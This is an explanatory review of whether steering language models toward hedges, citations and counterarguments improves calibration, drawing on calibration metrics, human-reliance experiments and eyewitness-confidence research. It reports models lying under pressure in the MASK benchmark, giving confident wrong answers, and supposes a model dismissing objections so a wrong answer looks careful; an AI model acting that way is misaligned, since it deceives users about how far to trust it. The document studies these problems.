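# Steering Language Models Toward the Signs of Honesty, and Whether Calibration Follows

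## What does it mean to look honest without being calibrated?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed direction to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, which makes some behaviour more or less frequent. The behaviour can be substantive, such as refusing a request, or stylistic, such as using hedges, citations or counterarguments. These stylistic features are *surface markers*, meaning visible features of an answer that people tend to read as signs of an honest speaker. Steering can make a marker more frequent, but that doesn't guarantee that the answers become truer, or even that the incorrect answers are the ones that get hedged.

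A model can hedge its answers without being calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. The title was wrong, and the correct year was 2001. If ChatGPT had put "I think it was" before the title, the answer would still have been false, but the hedge would have helped the reader by prompting doubt. Adding "according to the university's thesis catalogue" would have undone much of that help with an invented source. One answer can't show whether the hedge reflects the model's uncertainty, because a model that puts "I think" before every title, right or wrong, would write the same sentence.

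In practice, models usually give wrong answers without hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. In the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. A wrong answer without expressed doubt is a *confident error*, and people push models to hedge mainly to reduce the number of these errors.

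### Accuracy, honesty and doubt

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Honesty* is saying what one believes, even if the belief is wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first raised a fact in a prompt that gave the model a reason to say something false. Then they asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took the model's consistent answer as its belief. A statement that contradicted this belief counted as a lie, while a false belief reported faithfully counted as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

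The wrong dissertation title was probably not a lie in this sense. Kalai and his co-authors also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Ren and colleagues classify answers this inconsistent as showing no belief, so the model had nothing to contradict. The fault was in the wording, which expressed none of the doubt that could be measured from the spread of dates.

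*Internal uncertainty* is the doubt that researchers measure from a model's activations or from disagreement among its repeated answers. *Expressed uncertainty* is the doubt a listener would infer from the model's words. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define it as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer in context. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more uncertainty than "Bournemouth" when the question is which city is the 29th largest in England. Because this definition depends on the listener's interpretation, it is realistic but imprecise. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

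A model is honest in a broad sense if the uncertainty it expresses follows its internal uncertainty. But it still fails the user when its internal uncertainty is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. The user needs the model's confidence to match its correctness, which can happen in two ways.

### Three models and a hundred answers

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. *Discrimination*, which psychologists also call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

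| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

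ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Model A fills a single bin, with a gap of |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Model B also fills one bin and has no gap. Model C fills two bins and has no gap in either.

The *Brier score* is the mean of (c − z)², where c is the stated probability and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A's squared errors sum to 60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9² = 33 over 100 answers, for a score of 0.33. B's sum to 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24, for a score of 0.24. For C, the 45 right and 5 wrong answers at 90% contribute 0.45 and 4.05, and the 15 right and 35 wrong answers at 30% contribute 7.35 and 3.15. The sum is 15, for a score of 0.15.

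*AUROC* is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts each tie as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Every pair is a tie for A and for B, so both score 0.5. Model C has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the wrong one does in 75, and 750 are ties, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81.

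Going from A to B removes the overconfidence on average, but the user still can't tell which 40 answers are wrong. With C, a user who checks only the 50 low-confidence answers catches 35 of the 40 errors.

The Brier score can fall because of better calibration or better resolution, so a lower score alone does not show which one improved. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use a standard decomposition from weather forecasting, in which the score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A adds 0.09 of calibration error to it, B adds nothing, and C subtracts 0.09 of resolution. The step from A to B therefore lowers the score by the same amount as the step from B to C.

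The step from A to B also happens in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the model starting with almost all its confidence statements at a few high values, since this kind of training can reinforce only the values that the model tries. Training shifted weight among those few values until the average came closer to the accuracy. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

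The worse of two confidence signals can even have the lower ECE. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions put to small Qwen models. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed close to the average success rate, but it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which half the answers on a task are right, and an estimator gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Anyone who trusts only the answers above 0.5 will never make a mistake, yet the estimator's ECE is 0.25, while an estimator that gives 0.5 to every answer has a perfect ECE of zero.

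Verbal hedges can be analyzed like numeric confidence by ranking hedged answers below unhedged ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But their AUROC was only 0.56, because most errors had no hedge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found the same weakness in a Qwen model, although its hedges were better ordered. When the model marked a claim from memory as confident, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for "likely" or a similar phrase and 28.3% for "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no hedge word, and those were right 58.7% of the time, close to the model's overall rate of about 62%, so users could learn almost nothing from the wording of those answers. More hedging could help a model like this one if the new hedges tracked accuracy as well as the existing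 ones.

### How steering adds a marker

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that each layer of the network computes vectors of numbers, called *activations*, that represent the text so far. The layers pass this representation along a channel called the residual stream, and the final layer's version determines which token is likely to come next. Steering changes the representation partway through the layers.

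To build a steering vector for hedging, a researcher first collects two sets of examples, one with hedged answers and one with plain answers, and runs both through the model. At a chosen layer the researcher records the activation h for each example, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean of h over the hedged examples − mean of h over the plain examples

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and v points from plain toward hedged. Then, while the model writes a new answer, the researcher replaces the activation at that layer:

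h′ = h + αv

The later layers process h′ as they would any other activation, and the model's weights don't change. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of this method, which took the difference in activations between a single pair of opposed prompts, such as love and hate. Later, it became common to average over many pairs and add the result at every token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this approach and several variants.

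The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive value pushes the model toward hedging, a negative value pushes it away, and zero has no effect. The size of α is hard to compare across experiments. Ji and colleagues scale v to a length of one, so the same α makes less difference in a model with larger activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, scale v to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so α = 0.5 is a shift half as long as a typical activation.

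What v contains depends on how the two sets of examples differ, and they may differ in more than hedging. Ji and colleagues contrast questions that drew uncertain answers with questions that drew certain ones. The questions that drew uncertain answers are presumably harder, so the vector may partly reflect difficulty as well as wording. Miao and Ungar instead take the difference within each question, using eleven framings that ask for different levels of confidence. This holds difficulty fixed, so the remaining difference is mainly in expressed confidence.

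In *uniform steering*, every question gets the same v and the same α, so the added vector contains no information about which answers are right. If hedges separate right answers from wrong ones better after uniform steering, the improvement must come from how the rest of the network responds to the added vector. *Question-specific steering* sets α separately for each question based on an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, often using a *probe*, a simple model that estimates that likelihood from the activations.

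### What a boosted marker could change

Steering may change only the wording, so that the model gives the same title it would have given anyway, with "I think" in front. Accuracy then stays the same. If every answer loses the same amount of confidence, the ranking of answers by confidence also stays the same, and so does AUROC. ECE improves only while there is overconfidence to remove. Lowering model A's confidence from 90% to 60% turns it into model B, but lowering it further to 40% brings its ECE back up to 0.20. Model C is already calibrated, so taking 20 points off each of its answers raises its ECE from 0 to 0.20 and leaves its AUROC at 0.81. If the steering is strong enough to turn every answer into "maybe", C's confidence also stops separating right answers from wrong ones.

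Steering all of a model's answers equally toward hedging could still make its hedges more informative. The model may have graded internal doubt that shows in its wording only when it is very strong. Steering would then lower that threshold, so that some shaky answers gain a hedge while sound ones do not. The hedges would better separate right answers from wrong ones, but only as far as the internal doubt tracks errors. The answers themselves would not change, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which changes how a model expresses uncertainty, need not correct a wrong answer.

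Steering might also move the model toward the style of careful writing. If people who hedge and cite sources also tend to be right, a model that learned from their writing could become more accurate when pushed toward their style. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found a similar effect with prompts in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They added phrases of certainty or uncertainty to trivia questions and had GPT-3 complete the answers. Accuracy averaged 47% after uncertain phrases and 40% after certain ones. On one set of questions, it was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". They traced the effect to the training text. In a large collection of posts from question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers.

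This evidence is about phrases in prompts to old models, and the gap had already shrunk to about three points in GPT-4. A more careful register also doesn't always improve content. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that an instruction to keep a strictly professional tone, with no limit on length or depth, made responses 12–20% less comprehensive. So if register is what matters, steering should change accuracy, perhaps for better or perhaps for worse, but there is no particular reason to expect discrimination to change with it. If steering raised model A from 60 right answers to 65 but left it with the same confidence in every answer, its AUROC would still be 0.5.

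The most hopeful possibility is that the added words lead the model to revise its answers. A language model conditions each new token on all the text so far, including its own output. After it writes "though this may be another student's thesis", it continues from a text that contains an alternative. If the model then abandons wrong answers more often than right ones, accuracy rises. If the remaining hedges are attached to the answers that held up least well against alternatives, discrimination rises too. A caveat can't change a final answer that comes before it. The effect probably also depends on the marker, since a counterargument gives the model much more content to use than "perhaps" does.

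The evidence on this last possibility is indirect. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on maths problems had an AUROC of 0.500 before it solved them and 0.791 afterwards, a gap close to that between models B and C. What a model has written can evidently inform its confidence. But working through a problem involves much more than adding a hedge, and the gains for factual recall were modest. Less encouragingly, Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence while the model was also solving the problem and found that accuracy fell further the harder they steered. This is also inconclusive, because the vector acts on the activations directly as well as through the words it leads the model to write. Accuracy may have fallen because the vector disrupted the problem-solving, not because of what the model wrote.

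## Which signs of honesty do people trust, and should they?

A hedge that carries no information about an answer can still change what the reader does with it. To separate the two effects, it helps to use the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A person who can't observe something directly, such as whether an answer is right, has to judge it through visible cues. *Cue validity* is how well a cue predicts the hidden fact, and *cue use* is how much the person relies on it. Both can be expressed as correlations. If a reader relies on one marker, and nothing else in the reader's judgement is related to whether the answer is right, then:

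correlation between trust and correctness = validity × use

The error rates in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that about 17% of the answers had a hedge, and that the correlation between not hedging and being right was about 0.18. If a reader's trust followed the hedges perfectly, it would therefore have a correlation of about 0.18 with correctness. If the reader's cue use were 0.5, the correlation would be about 0.09.

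Readers may ignore a marker that predicts accuracy or rely on one that doesn't. Steering makes the second mistake more likely. If a steered model hedges every answer, the hedge has zero validity. But readers learned what "I'm not sure" means from other people, and they may keep responding to it the same way.

### Confident witnesses

Psychologists call the tendency to believe confident speakers the *confidence heuristic*. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) argues that people without other information rely on confidence because they assume it predicts whether a speaker is right. Once they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they judge the speaker by that instead.

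Two earlier experiments, reported in Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues' *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), showed that errors can reverse people's preference for confident witnesses. Jarrett (2007) describes both in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either sure or unsure, and in half the versions made a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible unless the witness had made the mistake, in which case they found the unsure one more credible. In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. They first favoured the confident witness, but switched after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about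 what they were doing earlier that day.

The 2008 experiments also varied whether the witness had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated this test online and extended it. Two witnesses identified the same passenger in a car, one with confidence and one without. Participants said which witness they believed at the start, again after learning whether the identification was right, and again after learning what the witnesses could have seen. In one experiment (108 people), the identification was wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin who was friends with the driver. In the other (109 people), it was right, but neither witness could have seen the passenger's face.

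| Identification | Believed the confident witness at first | After learning if it was right | After learning about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with good evidence | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Right, with poor evidence | 65% | 74% | 49% |

The unconfident witness's credibility stayed between 3.8 and 4.1 on a six-point scale at all three measurements in both experiments, even when the doubtful identification turned out to be right. So listeners penalized overconfidence but not underconfidence. They might be as lenient with a language model that hedged every answer, although its hedges wouldn't help users tell which answers were wrong.

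Participants could correct for overconfidence only because the researchers told them which claims were true. To judge a speaker's calibration, a listener needs to learn whether the claims were right and remember how confidently the speaker made them. Knowing what evidence the speaker had also helps. People asking a chatbot often have none of this information, since they tend to ask about things they don't know.

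Judging a model's discrimination takes much more feedback than catching one confident error. *Wrong with Confidence* reports different error rates for hedged and unhedged answers. A user would have to check about 65 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Few users will check that many answers from a model they consult casually.

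Feedback may also fail to fully undo the influence of a confident model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after they stopped using the system, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it.

### How people respond to hedges

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people chose to rely on an answer that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise.

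In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with longer answers. They had three language models explain their answers in three ways, opening by saying the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and asked 179 people to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The estimates rose with each step toward certainty, for all three models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The explanations differed in more than their opening words, since the unsure versions often included reasons for doubt.

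Leaving out any expression of certainty or doubt also affects how much people trust an answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work in which people relied on such plain answers even more than on answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain". A model's errors can therefore mislead people even when it never claims to be certain.

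Rathi and his co-authors also tested whether hedges have the same effect in different languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English. Each participant saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the start of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, while French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

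Japanese speakers use weak expressions such as "I think" by default, so a Japanese hedge may be weaker evidence of the speaker's doubt. GPT-4o followed this norm when Rathi and colleagues prompted it to include an expression of confidence, and 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak. But people also relied more on its strong expressions in Japanese (79%, against 66% in English), and its strongly worded answers were wrong more often (14.9% against 11.3%). If reliance doesn't depend on correctness, the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it is the product of these two rates, which was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English.

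This suggests a limit on steering toward more hedges. If readers discount hedges in a language where they are common, they may also learn to discount them from a model that uses them constantly. The evidence is indirect, because languages differ in many other ways and each participant spent only a short time on the task.

The most informative experiment on hedges measured what people did as well as how much they trusted the answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear,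 but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so by design they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), while impersonal hedges did not.

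The impersonal hedges still influenced people on individual questions. Among people who saw them, agreement fell significantly, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. The first-person group's drop, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. First-person doubt seems to have worked more by making people wary of the whole system than by singling out particular answers. Even on unhedged answers, the first-person group gave the right answer 73.6% of the time, about ten points more often than the group that never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate.

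### When an uninformative hedge helps

These results support an objection to judging hedges only by their validity. If people trust a system too much, anything that makes them more careful can help, even if it is misplaced. When the AI was wrong, people who used it without hedges answered correctly 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI. Random hedges closed part of that gap.

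How far this argument goes depends on how often the AI is right. Kim and colleagues report users' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. For an AI that is right a share p of the time, the expected change from adding a hedge to an answer is therefore:

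−3.0p + 8.4(1 − p) percentage points

The change is positive when p is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, which lost 11.7 points on right answers and gained 15.2 on wrong ones, the limit is about 57%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same formula predicts a loss of about 2 points from first-person hedges and 9 from impersonal ones. The underlying estimates are noisy and people might respond differently to a more accurate system, so the exact limits matter less than the general pattern that an uninformative hedge helps less, and eventually does harm, as the model becomes more accurate.

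The same number of hedges would also help more if they were better placed. If an AI is right half the time, first-person hedges on a random half of its answers raise average accuracy by about 1.4 points on these figures, while putting all of those hedges on wrong answers would raise it by 4.2 points. This assumes that readers respond to each hedge as they did in the experiment, though they might rely on hedges more after learning that the hedges are informative.

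Steyvers and colleagues used a different method to estimate the benefit of better placement. They kept only people's responses to explanations whose wording matched the probability the model internally assigned to its answer, with unsure wording for low probabilities. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than with the models' ordinary explanations. With the ordinary explanations, people's AUROC was only about 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, so the wording left out useful information that the models had.

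Yet matching the wording to the probability did not make people's own answers more accurate, whereas in the medical experiment even random hedges helped. A likely explanation is that the medical participants could look up the answer elsewhere, and doubt is of little use to readers who have no better way to find it. Medical participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The people in the experiments by Steyvers and his co-authors had only the model's response and their own knowledge, and most were not experts. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

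### Citations people rarely check

A citation can make an answer look more credible, or it can lead the reader to a source that confirms or contradicts the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, mostly measured the first effect. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw valid citations, found by searching the web for pages relevant to the answer, and others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

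Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with either one or five citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant.

The results don't establish the abstract's claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. In the main regression, having a citation raised trust by 0.394 points, and a random citation lowered it by 0.268 points compared with a valid one. Both effects were significant, and together they imply that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none. Ding and colleagues report no test of that difference. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, its standard error is about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than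 they are.

The experiment shows that people trusted answers with valid citations more than answers with random ones, but not whether random citations increase trust compared with no citations. The only direct comparison of random citations with none is limited to answers whose random citations participants checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

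Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and checking meant just hovering over a citation to see its web address. Such infrequent checking makes the average trust gap of 0.27 points between valid and random citations hard to explain. If people noticed random citations only by checking them, and checked about one answer in ten, each check would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points to produce that gap, but checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for valid citations. Part of the gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

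Checking a random citation didn't reduce people's trust in the chatbot's later answers either. The confident witnesses, by contrast, lost most of their support after one error. An irrelevant web address may be a weaker sign of unreliability than a false statement, or people may not have realised the address was irrelevant.

Even the valid citations had limited value as evidence. The system found them after the chatbot had written its answer, so they played no part in producing it. The researchers also didn't measure whether the answers were right. Whether models' citations support their claims is a separate question.

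### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people catch errors. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had Theta answer half of the questions correctly, so they knew which answers were wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Participants agreed not to search the internet themselves.

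| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a valid marker should.

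The best format depends on how accurate the model is. If a response already has sources, adding an explanation makes people 6.5 points more accurate when the model is right and 8.7 points less accurate when it is wrong. On these figures, adding the explanation helps users overall only if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. As with hedges, a format that makes people more trusting is more useful when the model is more accurate.

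In the experiment with Theta, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for people who had no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful people were more likely to do so. Still, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta because its answer conflicted with the sources. Others treated the presence of sources as a sign of credibility, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they came without sources. Judging answers by whether they have sources works only if the model attaches sources more often to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Steering a model uniformly toward citing sources would break that link between sources and correctness.

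Longer explanations also raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was (about 9 words). People's confidence in the answer rose with length, but their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference. Adding hedges, citations or counterarguments also tends to make an answer longer, so in steering experiments a rise in trust might come from the extra words rather than the marker.

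Explanations can still help when their content exposes an error. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave put the share at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the inconsistencies at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests a risk in polishing explanations, because steering that removes contradictions without correcting the answer would remove one of the few signs of error that readers notice.

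### Counterarguments

Research on persuasion compares *one-sided messages*, which give only the case for a claim, with *two-sided messages*, which also mention objections. In Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of this research, two-sided messages that refuted the objections were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones. In advertising, they were more credible but not reliably more or less persuasive.

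These experiments tested persuasion by people and advertisers, so language models may have different effects. If the pattern carries over, counterarguments raise trust most when the model dismisses them. This is worrying because a model can dismiss an objection just as easily when its answer is wrong. After giving the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, for example, a model could add that some catalogues list a different title but that it belongs to an early draft. The answer would look more careful, and the reader would have less reason to check it. An objection the model leaves open would probably work more like a hedge and lower reliance. That would help readers who trust the model too much, but the objection would identify errors only if the model raised stronger objections to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

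Counterarguments could plausibly acquire that kind of validity. The psychology paper *Reasons for Confidence* proposes that people become overconfident partly because they give more weight to evidence for their chosen answer than to evidence against it. If so, writing down the relevant evidence before choosing an answer or rating their confidence should improve their calibration. A model that adds an objection only after stating its answer and confidence may miss this benefit.

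## When does an eyewitness's confidence predict accuracy, and what breaks the link?

Jennifer Thompson hesitated over a photo lineup for nearly five minutes before she chose Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. "I think this is the guy," she said. The police then gave her feedback that supported her choice, and she grew more certain. At Cotton's trial in 1985 she identified him with confidence, and the jury convicted him largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The real attacker, Bobby Poole, wasn't in either lineup she saw.

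Wixted and Wells (2017) argue in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that the court relied on the wrong statement of confidence. Thompson's hesitation and her "I think" were good evidence that she might be mistaken. Her later certainty revealed little about her memory of the attacker, because the feedback had helped create that certainty. In the DNA exonerations that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the witnesses who had misidentified defendants were also all highly confident at trial, but most of their first identifications had been hesitant.

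### Why early studies found a weak link

In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime and later look at a lineup. It contains one suspect and several *fillers*, people who resemble the suspect but are known to be innocent. The suspect is the culprit in some lineups and an innocent person in others. Participants pick someone or reject the whole lineup, and then rate their confidence.

Early researchers usually found a correlation between 0 and 0.20 between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy. A 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone, but many later papers cited it as evidence of a weak link. Courts also concluded that the link was weak, and New Jersey instructs jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

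Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. For such witnesses it depends only on how widely their confidence varies and on the share p who are right:

correlation = standard deviation of confidence / √(p(1 − p))

Suppose half of the witnesses are 60% confident, the other half are 80% confident, and both groups are right as often as they expect. Then the overall accuracy, p, is 0.7, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 / 0.46, or about 0.22. Model C in the earlier example was also perfectly calibrated, but it was 90% confident in half its answers and 30% confident in the other half, so its correlation is about 0.61.

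A low correlation does show that confidence separates right from wrong answers only modestly across the whole group. But a juror needs to know how often witnesses are right when they are as confident as the one testifying. A calibration curve shows this by plotting the share of right answers at each level of confidence. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses with 0–20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time. Yet the correlations in the same data were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people the witnesses had to identify.

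*Confidence-accuracy characteristic* (CAC) curves, which Laura Mickes introduced in 2015, narrow the question further. They leave out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that those witnesses are wrong and won't prosecute the filler. At each level of confidence, a CAC curve plots:

suspect accuracy = guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

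Many experiments don't designate an innocent suspect. Researchers then estimate how often one would be picked by dividing the number of wrong picks from lineups without the culprit by the number of people in the lineup. Wixted and Wells give an example with eight-person lineups in which highly confident witnesses make 80 correct picks when the culprit is present and 80 wrong picks when the culprit is absent. A calibration curve includes all 80 wrong picks, so accuracy is 80 / 160, or 50%. A CAC curve counts only an eighth of them, or 10, as picks of an innocent suspect and excludes the other 70 as filler picks, so accuracy is 80 / 90, or 89%.

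The two curves can therefore give very different impressions of the same witnesses. In a six-person lineup, the conversion that Wixted and Wells use would turn the 84.9% from Brewer and Wells's experiment into about 97%, and the 26.6% into about 68%. Part of the high accuracy on CAC curves comes from the lineup's design rather than the witnesses' knowledge of their own memories, because most wrong guesses land on fillers, who are known to be innocent. A person reading a chatbot's answer has no such check on its errors, so calibration curves are the closer comparison.

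### The five pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells limit their claim about confidence to a witness's first identification under what they call *pristine* conditions:

1. The lineup has only one suspect, so a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
3. The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be in the lineup.
4. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect and so can't give hints.
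5. The officer records the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone comments on the choice.

Thompson's photo lineup failed the first condition because every man in it was a suspect. Wixted and Wells compare such a lineup to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answers.

Wixted and Wells reanalysed 20 experiments whose designs aimed at fair lineups and asked witnesses for their confidence within five minutes. In most of these, highly confident witnesses who picked a suspect were right 95–100% of the time. In the 15 experiments that used a 100-point scale, suspect accuracy averaged 97.1% at 90–100% confidence and 63.7% at 0–20% confidence, when random picking would have given 50%. Accuracy ranged from 94.2% to 99.7% at the top of the scale and from 37.5% to 83.3% at the bottom. When Wixted and Wells counted filler picks as errors, average calibration was almost perfect.

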